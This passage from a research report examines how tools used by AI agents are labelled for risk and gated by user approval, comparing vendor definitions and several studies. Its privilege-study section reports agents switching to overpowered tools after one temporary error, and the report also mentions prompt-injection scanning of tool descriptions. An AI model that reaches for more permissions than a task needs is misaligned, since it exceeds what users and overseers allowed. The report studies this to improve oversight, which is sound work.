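All these studies gave their raters a common guide, but the parties in the six agent cases don't have one. If one group of raters used MCP's definition of "destructive" and another used Yao and colleagues' guide, the raters within each group could agree perfectly (a kappa of 1) while the two groups disagreed about every email tool.

Guides can differ even within one company. OpenAI's review requirements classify web search as open-world because it reaches the public internet. OpenAI's *Define tools* applies the label only to tools that "can affect public or external systems", which a search normally can't do. *Define tools* also counts outcomes that are difficult to reverse as destructive, while the review requirements refer to irreversible outcomes. A developer who carefully follows one page could therefore choose labels that are wrong under the other.

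None of the studies had different groups label the same tools using different guides, so none measured coherence between guides. Researchers could measure it with fairly little work by labeling Yan's 120 tools under MCP's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions, then calculating kappa for each pair. The earlier comparison of five ordinary tools found two conflicts and one unclear case, but five hand-picked tools can't show how common conflicts are.

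### Rules that users write for themselves

Users could settle some of these conflicts with their own rules, such as "never delete anything". Yan tested whether such rules protect people. The study, run in August 2026, had 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in software, supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the tasks they had assigned, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

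One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions run and passed the rest to the user. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | User decides every action | Model filters first | User writes rules first |
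|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with its own rules had the weakest protection, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only its difference from the group that decided every action remained statistically reliable.

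The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 and usually said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every private-data action in the script was unrequested, so a "never" rule for private data would not have blocked anything participants had asked for. Ten people chose "never" and 23 chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 later let the assistant read their private messages.

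People who chose "never" didn't see prompts for those actions, so the people who did answer may have been more permissive. But the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked, so that difference can't explain the weaker result. We can't tell from Yan's study why approval was so common.

Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it even though they didn't request it. But some approvals contradicted participants' earlier answers. Before the simulation, participants had answered "never" to 56 of the unrequested actions that their rules later turned into prompts, yet they approved 24 of those actions. People may be more careful in real use, since the simulation involved no real money or messages and the whole session took about 11 minutes.

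Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, and even the best-protected group let about 40% of the unrequested actions through. This matters for measuring coverage because nearly every list in this comparison treats asking the user as the safe outcome.

### Labels that the agent can see

Showing labels to the agent might prevent some bad calls before anyone has to approve them. In the privilege study, an agent could finish each task with either ordinary or overpowered tools. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, though a retry would have worked. The overpowered tools worked the first time, which gave the agent a reason to use them.

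The researchers added notes to the tools' descriptions, such as "[Privilege: administer, cost 8/10]". In other runs, they told the model to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after a failure, to retry or look for another tool at the same level. The table shows how often five of the eight models finished the task without using an overpowered tool.

| Model | Nothing added | Labels | Instruction | Both |
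|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Labels alone mostly changed the order in which models tried the tools. In one publishing task, Qwen3.5-397B without labels or the instruction switched to an overpowered tool after one error. With labels, it tried each of the three ordinary tools once before switching. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked. Claude's scores were low for a different reason. It usually reported the errors and stopped, so it rarely used an overpowered tool but left the task unfinished.

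None of these was a leading model when the researchers ran the tests in October 2026, so the percentages probably don't carry over to current agents. The broader result seems more likely to last. A label shows how powerful a tool is, but a model also needs a rule for what to do with that information.

Imperfect labels can still help in this way. In a smaller test with two local models, replacing 30% of the cost scores with random numbers preserved most of the benefit. Notes about response times, which were unrelated to privilege, didn't help any of the eight models and made two of them significantly more likely to turn to overpowered tools too soon.

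The retrieval study uses risk labels at an earlier point. An agent with thousands of tools available can't consider them all, so a program picks a few for the model to see. The study's program ranks each tool by

score = relevance − λ × risk

where λ sets how heavily risk counts. A stricter version also tries to show no more than one tool at risk level 3 or above in each list of five.

On the UltraTool collection, the version that ignored risk filled 18.8% of the places in its lists with risky tools, and the strict version cut this to 7.3%. But for tasks that need a risky tool, the share of lists that included a suitable one also fell, from 66.0% to 39.7%. The researchers measured only which tools an agent would have seen. They didn't run any agents to find out what they would do.

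A wrong label could do more harm here than in an approval dialog. If a program hides a tool because its risk level is too high, the user gets no prompt and may never learn that the tool existed. The final labels exactly matched the expert's only 60% of the time.

### Local knowledge or common criteria

The best argument for letting each party classify tools for itself is that it knows things a central body can't, but this knowledge helps only if whoever has it has a reason to act on it. Railway knew where PocketOS's backups were but didn't use that knowledge to hold the call. Server authors know what their code does, yet an estimated 90% of destructive tools act without any confirmation. Users know what they asked for, yet Yan's participants still approved most of the unrequested actions they saw under their own rules.

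Local decisions are also faster. Anthropic strengthened its auto mode within months, while an amendment to the UN list can take years to reach the rules for road and rail. But MCP servers also change quickly, often without users seeing it. Kraishan found that the odds of a serious security finding were about three times as high among servers that had changed silently. This is only a correlation, and frequently updated servers may contain more code. A server's popularity, freshness and licence had almost no relation to its security, so they are poor substitutes for a check.

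AI classifiers can label tools that nobody has labeled. Yan built one that reads a tool's name, description and argument format. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, it matched the main label people had assigned 90% of the time and their complete set of action labels 69% of the time. In a simulation on the full set of 120, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, and it blocked 4% that it should have let through. When it classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs. If every host used its own classifier, users would gain some coverage, but a host might require approval for a tool one day and not the next.

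Common criteria would make labels easier to compare. Majeed and colleagues note that without a standard mechanism for oversight, each application's developers decide independently how much control to impose. Common criteria wouldn't end disagreement, though, since many CVSS users gave different ratings when they scored the same flaws twice. The labelling studies suggest that they would work best for questions of fact, such as whether a tool sends something to another person.

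A shared default would also help with tools that nobody has labelled. Host makers would only have to agree on what a missing label means and act on it. Asking the user about every tool not labelled safe would remove most of the unapproved pairs in Yao and colleagues' comparison, but it would add many prompts.

Outsiders can audit a label only if they know what it is supposed to mean. They can do part of the audit without seeing any code. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only tools' names, descriptions and argument formats to look for tools that could pass a prompt injection to the model. The study examined 177 tools on 20 widely used servers, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. Its system found 94 of the 95 tools that testing confirmed as vulnerable. That figure doesn't count false alarms, and the method assumes that descriptions are truthful.

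Checking how a tool behaves is harder. Zhang and colleagues found that 16% of the servers in the official registry offered neither a downloadable package nor public source code. Among servers that offer a package, Afsar could start only about half on the first attempt. Corrections also have to reach the products that use a tool. Majeed and colleagues found no standard file in which applications list their MCP servers. The most common file name appeared in only 30.7% of the projects that used such a file, so it isn't easy to scan for the projects affected by an incorrect label.

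A central definition can also spread a mistake. If every host had relied only on MCP's definition of "destructive," their judgments would have been consistent, but none would have held back the gardening firm's email.

### Shared facts and separate thresholds

A middle course would be to agree on how to describe tools and leave each party to decide which descriptions require approval. Authors would still classify their own tools. Using Yan's three kinds of question, an author might describe an email tool like this (the field names are invented):

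```
{"name": "send_email",
 "_meta": {"action": "send",
           "data": "personal communication",
           "affects": "other people"}}
```

A host for programmers could let an email tool message colleagues without asking. A hospital could require approval for every message, and a directory could refuse to list the tool. These decisions would differ, just as the rules for lithium batteries differ between aircraft and lorries, but everyone would know that they depended on the tool's ability to send email.

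Reversibility would be the hardest fact to record, because it depends on backups and permissions the author may not know about. Authors would have to state the conditions under which an action can be reversed, much as the UN classifies explosives together with their packaging.

Independent checkers couldn't test every tool, just as the small team behind NIST's vulnerability database can't keep up with its growing backlog. The checkers could start with labels that remove an approval step, such as "read-only", because errors there matter most. Wrong scores were tolerable in the privilege study, but that doesn't apply here because the study's labels only influenced a model and didn't let calls run unattended.

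Checks would also have to keep up with updates. Kraishan recommends that the MCP registry keep a version of each server's tool definitions and show hosts what has changed. When a tool's definition changed, a host could then go back to asking about the tool until someone had checked the new definition. Checkers would still have to rerun the tools occasionally, since a tool's code can change while its definition stays the same.

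Somebody would have to pay for this work. OpenAI and Anthropic already do some of it for their own directories and could share their results, but a developer might reasonably object to letting one company's reviewers decide how a competitor's product treats a tool.

Even a well-run scheme would cover only actions that someone has written a tool for. It would not cover the gardening firm's permit application unless the council described its own form through something like WebMCP.
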